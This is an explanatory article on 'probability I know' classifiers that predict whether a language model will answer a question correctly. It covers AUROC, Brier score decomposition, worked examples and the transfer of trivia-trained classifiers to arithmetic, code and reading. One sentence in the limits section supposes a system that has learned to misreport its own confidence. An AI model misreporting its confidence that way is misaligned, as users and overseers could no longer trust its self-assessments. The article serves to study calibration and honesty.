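# How "probability I know" classifiers trained on trivia transfer to arithmetic, code and reading

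## What a "probability I know" classifier predicts and how its transfer is measured

A large language model will answer almost any question, including questions it has no means of getting right. A "probability I know" classifier, built on top of such a model, takes in only the question and estimates the probability, written P(IK), that the model will answer it correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained such classifiers on trivia questions, then tested them on arithmetic, word problems, Python functions and passage completion. The classifiers often still ranked the new questions usefully, but their probabilities were badly off. How both can be true depends on what P(IK) means and which score is used to grade it.

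### Predicting success and judging an answer

Kadavath and colleagues define P(IK), the "probability I know", as the probability a model assigns to answering a question correctly when its answers are sampled at temperature 1, meaning from its unmodified distribution over next words. They compare this prediction with the ground-truth P(IK), the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. With 30 samples per question, a question the model answers correctly 20 times has a ground-truth P(IK) of about 0.67. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses the same method with 20 samples, which gives 21 possible values from 0/20 to 20/20.

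This definition counts lucky guesses as knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out to the 2022 team that if a model is asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100, a random guess is right about three times in four. A model that guesses randomly would therefore have a ground-truth P(IK) near 0.75, even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

P(True) is a different quantity, the probability that one particular answer is correct. For example, a model asked who the third president of the United States was might answer "James Monroe". To measure P(True), the 2022 team put the question and that answer back into the model's input with the options true and false, and took the probability that the model gave to "true". This needed no extra training, though the probabilities were poorly calibrated until the prompt included some worked examples. If half of the model's samples are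 "Thomas Jefferson" and half are "James Monroe", P(IK) for the question should be 0.5, while P(True) should be close to 1 for Jefferson and close to 0 for Monroe.

The distinction is whether the input includes a response, and it also applies when one model predicts the success of another. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) has an "answerless" prompt, which gives a question and the name of a model and asks whether that model will respond correctly. Another of its prompts includes the response and asks for a percentage.

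Kadavath and colleagues wanted to predict whether a model knows the answer before it gives one because they were interested in honesty. They treat a system's ability to recognise what it does and does not know as a prerequisite for reporting its confidence faithfully. A trustworthy P(IK) would also let a system abstain. It could decline a question, look something up or pass the matter to a person before it generates an answer and before a user reads a wrong one. Some models already reply "I don't know" sometimes, and Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found in *No Answer Needed* that these replies correlate strongly with the score of a predictor that sees only the question.

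### Fine-tuning, probes and the transfer test

The 2022 team got its scores by fine-tuning a trained model, which means continuing to train it on new examples so that the weights of the whole network change. These examples paired questions with outcomes. The team added a value head, a small output layer that returns a single number alongside the usual next-word probabilities, and read the prediction from it at the last token (word or word fragment) of the question.

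A linear probe leaves the model frozen. It reads the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes the question, and combines them in a weighted sum. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, a typical probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the activations after the model has read the question and before it has produced any part of an answer, and they describe what their probes find as a correctness direction: a direction in the space of activations along which the questions a model will get right separate from those it will get wrong.

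The choice of method affects how to interpret a good score. Fine-tuning changes the network, so a fine-tuned classifier may have learned the skill it displays during training. A linear probe can learn much less, so its success is better evidence that the information was already in the network. This evidence is still not conclusive, because activations also encode simple facts about the text, such as its length and which words it contains. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* controls for this with a baseline that uses only word statistics and token lengths. If the probe cannot beat that baseline, its score may reflect only these surface features.

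An in-distribution test uses new questions of the same type as the training questions, such as trivia the classifier has not seen. An out-of-distribution test uses another type, such as arithmetic. A classifier could do well on new trivia by learning patterns specific to the trivia set, for example that the model tends to get obscure sports results wrong, but those patterns would not help with arithmetic. If its scores still help predict which arithmetic questions the model gets right, the classifier must have learned something more general. This could be self-knowledge or an ability to judge how hard questions are in general, and the transfer test alone cannot distinguish between them.

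### Ranking: AUROC

An operator could use P(IK) to decide which questions a system should decline to answer. Declining the tenth of questions with the lowest scores depends only on the order of the scores, while declining every question that scores below 0.5 depends on their absolute values.

Order is what AUROC measures (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer scores higher than a randomly chosen question it cannot. With $n_1$ answerable questions, $n_0$ unanswerable ones and scores $s$,

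$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{answerable}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unanswerable}} \left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

Each possible pair of an answerable and an unanswerable question gets one point if the answerable question scores higher and half a point if they tie. The result is the total divided by the number of pairs. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Halving every score doesn't change the result.

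The formula requires a yes or no for each question, but ground-truth P(IK) is a fraction, so Kadavath and colleagues count a question as known if more than half of the samples are correct. A question with 16 correct samples out of 30 therefore gets the same label as one with 30 out of 30. A classifier that reproduced the ground-truth fraction exactly would give the first question a score of 0.53 and appear underconfident against its label of 1.

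A P(IK) classifier gives the same number to every answer to a given question, so its AUROC for picking out the correct answers among several attempts at one question is always exactly 0.5. *Pinocchio* (2026) uses this fact to check that a predictor that reads both question and answer does more than gauge difficulty. On 397 questions where some models' responses were right and others' wrong, the predictor reached an average within-question AUROC of 0.726. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for probes on hidden states early in a model's reasoning. The probes added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. P(IK) can therefore be graded fairly only by AUROC over questions, not over answers.

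### Calibration error and base rate

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the questions that score around 0.7, the model should get about 70 percent right. To turn this into one number, the 2022 team sorted the predictions, cut them into ten bins with equally many predictions in each, and compared the average prediction $x_b$ in each bin with the observed success rate $y_b$:

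$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} |y_b - x_b|$$

This is the expected calibration error. Zero is perfect.

A predictor can also have zero calibration error without distinguishing the questions a model can answer from those it can't. The base rate, $p$, is the share of questions in a test set that the model answers correctly. A predictor that gives every question the score $p$ has no calibration error, but it is useless for deciding which questions to decline. It would also need the value of $p$, which a trivia-trained classifier does not have on a new task.

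### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score tries to reward ordering and calibration together. It is the mean squared gap between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that, on average, a predictor minimises the score only by giving the true probabilities. He also works out two reference points. A predictor that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25 on any test set, and one that always gives the base rate $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25 and often far below it.

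One can split the Brier score into parts by putting questions with the same score into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ questions, all with the score $s_k$, and the model gets a fraction $o_k$ of them right. Within the group, the mean squared gap equals $(s_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1 - o_k)$. The squared distance is avoidable, since a better score would have matched the group's success rate. The remainder, $o_k(1-o_k)$, is the scatter of outcomes around that rate, which no single score for the group could remove. Averaged over all groups, the scatter comes to $p(1-p)$ minus a term for how far the groups' success rates lie from the base rate. Put together, that gives

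$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(s_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - p)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. Forecasters call the calibration term "reliability", although a high value means poor calibration. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same result more simply. It computes Brier scores for three sets of predictions: the original scores, a recalibrated version in which each score is replaced by the success rate of its group, and the constant base rate. The calibration term is the Brier score of the original predictions minus that of the recalibrated ones. Resolution is the Brier score of the constant base rate minus that of the recalibrated predictions.

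A value head rarely returns exactly the same score twice, so nearly every question ends up in its own group, with a success rate of 0 or 1. Resolution then automatically takes its maximum value and the calibration term equals the whole Brier score, which makes the decomposition uninformative. The usual remedy is to bin nearby scores, but *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) shows that binning adds two terms, one for the variation of scores within a bin and one for how those scores vary with the outcomes. In its example of sea temperature forecasts, the three classic terms with few bins overestimated the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25 percent.

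### Ten questions worked through

If a model answers six of ten questions correctly, and a classifier gives those six a score of 0.3 and the other four a score of 0.1, the classifier's AUROC is 1. This is because in all 24 pairs of one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the one it got right has the higher score.

The Brier score is

$$\frac{6 \times (0.3-1)^2 + 4 \times (0.1-0)^2}{10} = \frac{2.94 + 0.04}{10} = 0.298$$

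which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 0.5 every time. The classifier has sorted the questions perfectly and still loses to a constant.

The base rate is 0.6, so uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Resolution is $0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24$, the highest possible value. The calibration term is $0.6 \times (0.3-1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.1-0)^2 = 0.294 + 0.004 = 0.298$. The Brier score is $0.298 - 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.298$, and nearly all of it comes from the six questions that the model could answer but to which the classifier gave a probability of only 0.3. The table compares other predictors on the same ten questions, so uncertainty is 0.24 throughout.

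| Predictor | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 if answerable, 0.1 if not | 1 | 0.298 | 0.24 | 0.298 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.6 (the base rate) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 if answerable, 0.3 if not | 0 | 0.522 | 0.24 | 0.522 |
| 1 if answerable, 0 if not | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The backwards predictor in the fourth row has full resolution because resolution measures only how well the scores separate the questions, not which group should score higher. Resolution therefore can't replace AUROC.

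Relabelling 0.3 as 1 and 0.1 as 0 is enough to turn the first row into the last. Zhu and Ebert, writing about the verification of weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. A low AUROC is therefore a more serious failure of transfer than poor calibration. Relabelling still requires knowing how the model did on a sample of the new questions, so someone with only trivia results cannot do it. Without it, a rule that abstains whenever the score is below 0.5 would decline all ten questions, including the six that the model would have got right.

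### Test sets the model rarely solves

Suppose instead that a test set has 100 questions and the model solves five. A predictor that gives 0 to every question has a Brier score of 0.05, which looks excellent next to 0.25, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. A classifier that gives 0.5 to the five solved questions and 0.3 to the other ninety-five orders them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is $(5 \times 0.25 + 95 \times 0.09)/100 = 0.098$, about twice as bad as that of the predictor that always gives 0.

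Because of this effect, Kadavath and colleagues call their Brier scores for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that their largest model mostly failed, somewhat misleading. In their P(True) results, small models also earn low Brier scores on tasks where almost all their answers are wrong. The chance level of 0.25 given in their glossary is therefore easy to beat on any test set whose base rate $p$ is far from one half. The score to beat is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 when the model solves 5% of the questions.

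Comparing Brier scores between tasks is risky for the same reason. Hoessly simulated predictions of osteoporosis, which 7 percent of the people in his data had, and of smoking, at 26 percent. Osteoporosis predictions that were all 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, better than the 0.168 for flawless smoking predictions. The comparison is risky even when base rates are equal. On a test set where a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, the true probabilities score 0.25 when one answer per question is graded. On a test set where it always answers half of the questions correctly and never the other half, they score 0, though the base rate is 0.5 in both cases. Comparing two classifiers on the same test set is fair, because a lower Brier score there means, chance aside, that the probabilities are closer to the truth.

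## The 2022 experiment: training on trivia and testing on other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues studied four language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They left out smaller models, which did badly on many of their tests. For the P(IK) experiments, they used pure language models, trained only to predict the next token in 850 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of it code. These models had no further training to make them chat assistants and no extra training on Python.

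Each classifier learned to predict whether the model it was built on would answer correctly. The team trained the classifiers on trivia because TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with reference answers, has a large training set.

### From a trivia question to thirty labels

To find out which questions a model could answer, the team first sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. They put ten other TriviaQA questions, picked at random, and their answers before each question so that the model would answer in a form the marking program could recognise. The program compared strings, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if it was in an unexpected form.

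The training labels therefore record what the model could do before fine-tuning changed its weights, so strictly speaking the classifier predicts the success of the model it started from. Its input includes the ten worked examples as well as the question.

The obvious training target for a question with 20 correct answers out of 30 is the fraction 0.67. The team reached it indirectly. They put 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" into the training set, and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". For a classifier that gives the question the score $s$, the cross-entropy loss (the standard training penalty for yes-or-no predictions) over those 30 copies is

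$$L(s) = -\left[\,20 \ln s + 10 \ln (1-s)\,\right]$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $20/s = 10/(1-s)$, which gives $s = 2/3$. So the score that minimises the loss is the fraction of correct answers, even though each label is a yes or a no.

Even at that best score, the loss is about 0.64 per copy because the same input appears with contradictory labels. These labels make training noisy, and the team found they needed unusually large batches. Each weight update used 7,680 datapoints, equivalent to 256 questions with 30 copies each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a third of the rate used in pretraining.

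### A value head instead of an answer in words

The value head exists at every token position, but the team trained it only at the last token of the input, where they also read the score at test time. They fine-tuned the whole network along with the head. A few examples in the prompt had been enough to make P(True) work, but the value head starts out untrained, so it needs fine-tuning.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version without a value head. They asked the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They hoped that a prompt containing a few questions from a new task, each with a suitable confidence level, might help the model adjust to that task without further training. Early experiments showed no major gains of this kind, so they continued with the value head, though they thought the verbal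 version was worth trying again.

That is weak evidence against stating confidence in words, and other work from the same year was more encouraging. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to give an answer and a phrase such as "90% confidence", and tested it on mathematics tasks. The stated levels remained moderately calibrated when the test questions differed from the training questions. But GPT-3 was rating an answer it had just produced, which is closer to P(True) than to P(IK), so the result doesn't show whether the abandoned version would have carried over from trivia to code.

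Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask a model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They trained seven open models on this judgement, and AUROC on factual questions rose in all seven, by between 0.010 (the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) and 0.255 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version). These gains show that the method can be trained, but they are on factual questions, so they leave open how far it transfers to other kinds of task.

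### Trivia results and the effect of model size

The classifier built on the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA questions it had not seen in training. The larger classifiers were also very well calibrated on trivia, while the smallest had more calibration error.

For the transfer tests the team used four other tasks. Mixed-Arithmetic consists of sums that a program generated. LAMBADA asks for the missing word in a passage of fiction. The Python task gives the beginning of a file from GitHub, up to a function's name and description, and asks for the function's code, which must pass a test. GSM8K contains the school-level word problems. (The team also names HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, as a test, and collected the GitHub functions because HumanEval is small.)

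They established the ground truth as before, with 30 samples per question. The arithmetic, LAMBADA and GSM8K prompts each opened with ten examples from the same task. The GSM8K examples included written reasoning, so the model reasoned before it answered. The Python prompts had no examples. Moving a classifier from trivia to one of these tasks therefore changes both the prompt and the kind of question, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

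On arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA, the AUROC of the trivia-only classifier generally rose with model size. Calibration generally improved too, except on LAMBADA, where it was extremely poor because the classifier gave low scores to almost everything. There is no trend for GSM8K because the team tested only the largest model on it.

Kadavath and colleagues interpret the rising AUROC as a sign that larger classifiers generalise better. They may well be right, but each classifier predicts the successes of its own model, so the 800-million-parameter and 52-billion-parameter classifiers are tested against different labels on the same questions. The small models also got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, so there are few correct answers from which to estimate their AUROC. A cleaner test would have every classifier predict the successes of the same model.

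The team did run this kind of test for P(True), with models of each size judging answers written by models of every size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. Comparing models that judge only their own answers mixes these two opposing effects. The P(IK) results could hide a similar mix.

The team also measured the entropy of a model's answers, which is high when 200 samples for one question vary a lot and low when they agree. They reasoned that a model that knows an answer will keep repeating it. On HumanEval, entropy became less useful as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that were all correct. A trained P(IK) classifier doesn't have to rely on repetition, so it can avoid this failure.

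Among later open models, larger ones also tend to be better at predicting their own successes on factual questions, though the trend is uneven. Before any training on this judgement, Fu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.519 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, hardly better than chance, and 0.819 for the 32-billion one. The 7-billion model scored 0.724, slightly below the 3-billion model's 0.739.

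### The full results for the largest model

To measure how far the trivia-trained classifier falls short on other tasks, the team fine-tuned a second classifier on TriviaQA, LAMBADA, Mixed-Arithmetic and Python functions together. Its scores on these four tasks are an in-distribution reference for what the same network can achieve with direct training. GSM8K was in neither training set, so it is an unfamiliar task for both classifiers. All scores are for the 52-billion-parameter model.

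| Test task | AUROC, trivia-only | AUROC, four-task | Brier, trivia-only | Brier, four-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed-Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only classifier ranked questions better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on every task, though not by much on LAMBADA and GSM8K. On arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.428 above chance, or 88 percent of the four-task classifier's lead of 0.487. The share was 49 percent on Python functions and 30 percent on LAMBADA. Transfer therefore ranged from nearly complete to slight, for reasons that differ from task to task.

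Adding the other tasks to training did not reduce AUROC on trivia, which went from 0.864 to 0.873. The network could evidently hold good predictors for all four tasks at once, so lack of capacity does not explain the weak transfer. The trivia-only classifier did worse on the other tasks because it could not learn from trivia what makes a passage or a function hard for the model.

The four-task scores do not show that the pretrained model already "knew" which passages and functions it could handle, because a classifier can learn that skill during fine-tuning. For example, one trained on thousands of labeled arithmetic problems can learn that the model usually gets long multiplications wrong.

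The GSM8K row is the most interesting one for anyone who wants a classifier for unlabelled tasks, because neither classifier was trained on GSM8K. Training on four tasks instead of trivia alone raised the AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752. The four-task classifier was also better calibrated on GSM8K, but it was overconfident, whereas the trivia-only classifier was mostly underconfident.

### Comparing Brier scores between rows

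The trivia-only classifier had a much higher AUROC on arithmetic (0.928) than on Python functions (0.687). However, its Brier score, where lower is better, was worse on arithmetic (0.194) than on Python functions (0.164).

Both numbers are correct, but Brier scores depend on the base rate, and Kadavath and colleagues do not print the base rates beside the scores. As a made-up example, suppose the model could answer half of the arithmetic questions and a fifth of the Python ones. Someone who always gave the base rate would score 0.25 on arithmetic and 0.16 on Python. The classifier's 0.194 on arithmetic would then be clearly better than the base-rate score, and its 0.164 on Python slightly worse, even though 0.164 is the lower of its two scores.

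The same problem is worse on GSM8K. The trivia-only classifier scored 0.200, which is worse than always giving 0 if the model knows fewer than a fifth of the problems, and the team reports that few GSM8K problems had more than half of their samples correct.

Scores can be compared fairly within a row. On arithmetic, training the classifier on arithmetic cuts the Brier score by 78 percent, from 0.194 to 0.042, while the AUROC has little room left to rise. The trivia-only classifier's problem on arithmetic was therefore mostly the wrong level of confidence. On Python functions, the Brier score falls by only 34 percent although the AUROC rises by 0.194, so the trivia-only classifier ranked those problems poorly. On LAMBADA it has both faults, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

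### A yes-or-no label for a fraction

The Brier column is misleading in a second way, which affects every row, including trivia. Training pushed each predicted probability towards the fraction of correct answers, but for the table the team converted that fraction to a yes or a no, with the cutoff at one half. A classifier that predicts the fraction exactly can therefore still be penalized.

Take a question that the model answers correctly 21 times out of 30. The right prediction is 0.7, but the label is 1, so the penalty is $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. A classifier that wrongly claimed certainty would get no penalty. In general, if $f$ is the fraction of correct answers, a classifier that predicts $f$ exactly has the penalty

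$$\min(f,\ 1-f)^2$$

which is zero only when the model is always right or always wrong on that question. The table sets this beside the average penalty for the same prediction if one graded it against each of the 30 answers separately, which is $f(1-f)$.

| Correct samples | Fraction $f$ | Label | Penalty against the label | Average penalty against the 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
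| 12 of 30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 of 30 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the last column are larger, but that column is the fairer test. When predictions are scored against individual answers, none beats $f$ on average. Scoring against the yes-or-no label lets a classifier improve its score by pushing its predictions toward 0 or 1, because the best prediction is always one of those two values.

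How much of the published scores comes from this depends on how many questions have fractions near one half. If the fractions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a classifier that predicted every one exactly would have a Brier score of 1/12, or about 0.083, which is more than half of the 0.151 on trivia. Real trivia fractions probably cluster nearer 0 and 1, because a model often either has a fact or lacks it, and that would make the unavoidable part smaller. For comparison, Hoessly simulated flawless predictions of single yes-or-no events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found a median Brier score of 0.167. So under either way of grading, a Brier score well above zero doesn't prove that a predictor is bad.

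The conversion distorts AUROC less. A classifier that reproduced every fraction exactly would rank all the known questions above all the unknown ones and score a perfect 1. But AUROC then ignores the order within each group, so ranking a question with 17 correct samples above one with 30 would not lower the score.

Questions near the threshold also add some noise. With 30 samples, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points when the true rate is near one half. If a model would answer a question correctly 55 percent of the time over very many samples, a batch of 30 will still contain 15 or fewer correct answers more than a third of the time, and the question will be labeled "unknown". Many such questions in a task would limit the score of even an excellent classifier.

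Some of the 2022 GSM8K charts use a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because so few problems passed 0.5. The GSM8K row in the table uses 0.5, like the other rows.

### The authors' verdict and the limits of the design

Kadavath and colleagues conclude that "we only find partial generalization on this task". They describe the trivia-only results as decent, but significantly worse than the results of training on the other tasks. The table supports this conclusion for ranking, but "partial" overstates how well calibration generalized. Outside trivia, calibration was often quite poor, with mostly underconfident predictions.

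The team acknowledges that it tested only five datasets in which the model writes its own answers, and that it studied pretrained models almost exclusively. It describes its findings on size and generalisation as limited in power and scope, and expects models with later fine-tuning to be less well calibrated. A brief check on chat-style models, which used multiple-choice questions and not P(IK), found them badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes a model's probabilities less extreme, largely fixed this on three test sets. The team did not test whether a trivia-trained P(IK) classifier would transfer in the same way on a chat model.

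The paper states two more limits, both about what "knowing" means here. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, so the experiment can't separate knowing the truth from knowing what people usually say. If a reference answer repeats a common mistake, a model that makes the same mistake counts as knowing the answer. The experiment also doesn't cover deception, and a system that had learned to misreport its confidence might not follow the same trends as one that evaluates itself honestly.

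The experiment has limitations that the team does not list. It trained classifiers on trivia alone or on all four tasks, but never on another single task such as arithmetic, so the results don't show whether classifiers trained on trivia transfer unusually well or unusually badly. The published table also has no error bars, which matters little for LAMBADA, where the two classifiers differ by 0.247, but more for small differences such as the 0.009 on trivia.

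Later training can also make a classifier out of date, because its labels record what one model could do at one moment. Fu and colleagues show this effect on the yes-or-no judgement before they train it. When they taught their seven models new facts, accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the judgement fell in six. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Training the judgement after the new facts raised its AUROC to 0.790.

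## Sums and word problems: two kinds of mathematics, two results

The trivia-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.928 on Mixed-Arithmetic, higher than its 0.864 on trivia, but only 0.624 on the word problems of GSM8K. The gap probably has a lot to do with how much of a question's difficulty is visible before anyone tries to answer it.

### What Mixed-Arithmetic contains

The questions come from 19 templates, which Kadavath and colleagues list with an example each. They fall into five families.

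| Family | Digits per number | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 to 5 | What is 95,837 plus 27,060? | 122,897 |
| Subtraction | 1 to 5 | What is 423 minus 740? | -317 |
| Multiplication | 1 to 3 | What is 13 times 88? | 1,144 |
| Sum of five numbers | 1 to 3 | What is 38 + 82 + 43 + 19 + 45? | 227 |
| Product, then a sum or difference | 1 to 3 | What is 622 * 363 - 596? | 225,190 |

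The ten solved examples in the prompt give only the final number, so the model answers immediately, without showing any working. This makes the questions vary widely in difficulty. "4 plus 9" appears many times in a large language model's training text. The last question in the table probably never appears there, and the model has to produce its six-digit answer in one go.

Questions are easier to rank when their difficulty varies widely. If half of a test set is trivial and the other half nearly impossible, a rough estimate of difficulty is enough for a high AUROC. So the 0.928 doesn't mean that the classifier was better at judging the model's ability in arithmetic than in trivia.

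### What the ranking could rest on

The number of digits and the operation are both visible in the question, and they predict a great deal about whether a model will answer correctly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports the model's accuracy on nine types of sum. GPT-3 got 100 percent of two-digit additions right and 80.2 percent of three-digit ones. For subtraction, the figures were 98.9 and 94.2 percent. It got 25 to 26 percent of four-digit additions and subtractions right, and 9 to 10 percent of five-digit ones. On two-digit multiplication, it got 29.2 percent right.

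These figures are enough to work out how well a predictor would do if it looked only at the type of sum. Take a test set with equally many questions of each type, and let $a_i$ be the accuracy on type $i$ and $t_i$ the score the predictor gives to every question of that type. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j a_i(1-a_j)\left[\mathbf{1}(t_i > t_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(t_i = t_j)\right]}{\sum_i a_i \,\sum_j (1-a_j)}$$

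With the midpoints of the two ranges, a predictor that orders the questions by digit count alone has an AUROC of about 0.81. If it also takes into account that multiplication is harder than addition, it reaches about 0.91. The comparison with 0.928 is loose, because GPT-3 is a different model and Mixed-Arithmetic a different mix of questions, but it shows that a predictor can reach a very high AUROC on arithmetic without distinguishing between sums that have the same operation and digit count.

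The trivia-only classifier was trained without labelled sums, so it must have learned which sums are hard from something else. One guess is that trivia taught it to give unfamiliar text a lower score. An obscure name in a trivia question suggests that the model will answer wrongly, and a string of five-digit numbers is similarly unfamiliar. Kadavath and colleagues did not test this.

Lin and colleagues tested whether visible features of the questions could explain GPT-3's confidence, though they looked at its stated confidence in answers it had already given. They trained a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"), and compared it with the fine-tuned GPT-3 on new kinds of question. On multiplication and division, the simple model had a mean squared error (the same measure as the Brier score) of 0.177, against 0.127 for GPT-3.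 On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 100, the errors were almost the same, 0.297 for the simple model and 0.290 for GPT-3, though GPT-3 was better calibrated. They conclude that such heuristics cannot fully explain what GPT-3 learned, which seems right for multiplication and division but less clear for the questions with several correct answers.

A stricter test would compare only sums of the same type. For example, 10 times 10 and 87 times 68 are both two-digit multiplications, but a model is far more likely to get the first one right, so a classifier that tracks its own model's ability should score it higher. Kadavath and colleagues report a single AUROC pooled over all 19 templates and do not report one for each template. The pooled figure barely reflects how well the classifier ranks sums of the same type. On the GPT-3 test set above, only about 5 percent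 of the pairs that AUROC counts consist of two sums of the same type, so even perfect ranking within each type would raise the pooled AUROC by little more than 0.02.

Later work suggests that information of this finer kind is there to find. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used nothing but three-digit additions, so digit count and operation were the same throughout. They took 800 of them, half of which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, got wrong, and read the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. Most of their probes predicted with more than 90 percent accuracy whether the first digit of the answer would be right, where guessing would give 50 percent. (Most of the model's errors were in that digit.)

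The digits of the two numbers were already easy to read off in the model's early layers, but the probes did no better than chance there, so they were not simply doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer that the model has computed but sometimes fails to use. But they trained these probes on labelled sums, and neither experiment shows whether a classifier trained only on trivia would pick up the same signal.

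### Recalibration

The probabilities on arithmetic were also too low. Lin and colleagues found the same problem and traced it to a difference in difficulty between their training and test questions. GPT-3 had a median accuracy of 21 percent on the training questions and 65 percent on the test questions with several correct answers. The fine-tuned model kept giving the low confidence that had suited the harder questions. Something similar may have happened in the 2022 transfer from trivia to arithmetic, but without the base rates for the two tasks this is a conjecture.

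Recalibration fixes this by applying a function that maps each score to a better-calibrated probability. As long as the function always increases, the questions keep the same ranking by score, so the AUROC doesn't change.

There are two common ways to choose the function, and scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, part of the documentation for a Python machine-learning library, covers both. The sigmoid method fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, $A$ and $B$, to the scores $f$:

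$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(Af + B)}$$

The curve rises when $A$ is negative. The isotonic method can fit any non-decreasing step function, so it can correct more kinds of distortion than the sigmoid, but it needs more than about 1,000 labelled examples to be reliable. It also gives all scores on the same step the same value, and these ties can shift AUROC slightly. The sigmoid suits small samples and works best when the original scores are underconfident by a similar amount at the top and the bottom.

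In the ten-question example, the six questions the model got right scored 0.3 and the other four scored 0.1. A fit with no constraint would push these scores to 1 and 0, which is too confident for ten examples. A less extreme curve, with $A = -22$ and $B = 4.4$, raises 0.3 to about 0.9 and leaves 0.1 at about 0.1. The Brier score drops from 0.298 to 0.01. AUROC remains 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 now accepts the six questions the model can answer.

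A curve fitted on one task can do harm on another, so the labels have to come from the new task. Suppose the classifier gives the same scores on a harder set of ten questions, where the model gets three of the six questions at 0.3 right and none of the four at 0.1. The original scores have a Brier score of 0.178 there. The curve from the easier set raises the 0.3s to 0.9, and the Brier score gets worse:

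$$\frac{3 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 3 \times (0.9-0)^2 + 4 \times (0.1-0)^2}{10} = 0.25$$

The best that any remapping could do on this set is 0.15, by giving 0.5 and 0.

The trivia-only classifier has the same problem. Its scores were already well calibrated on trivia but are too low on arithmetic, so no single correction curve works for both. This hardly matters for generated sums, since a program can produce thousands of new ones with their answers. Labels are much harder to get for the tasks where an operator would most want a P(IK) score, because nobody has the reference answers.

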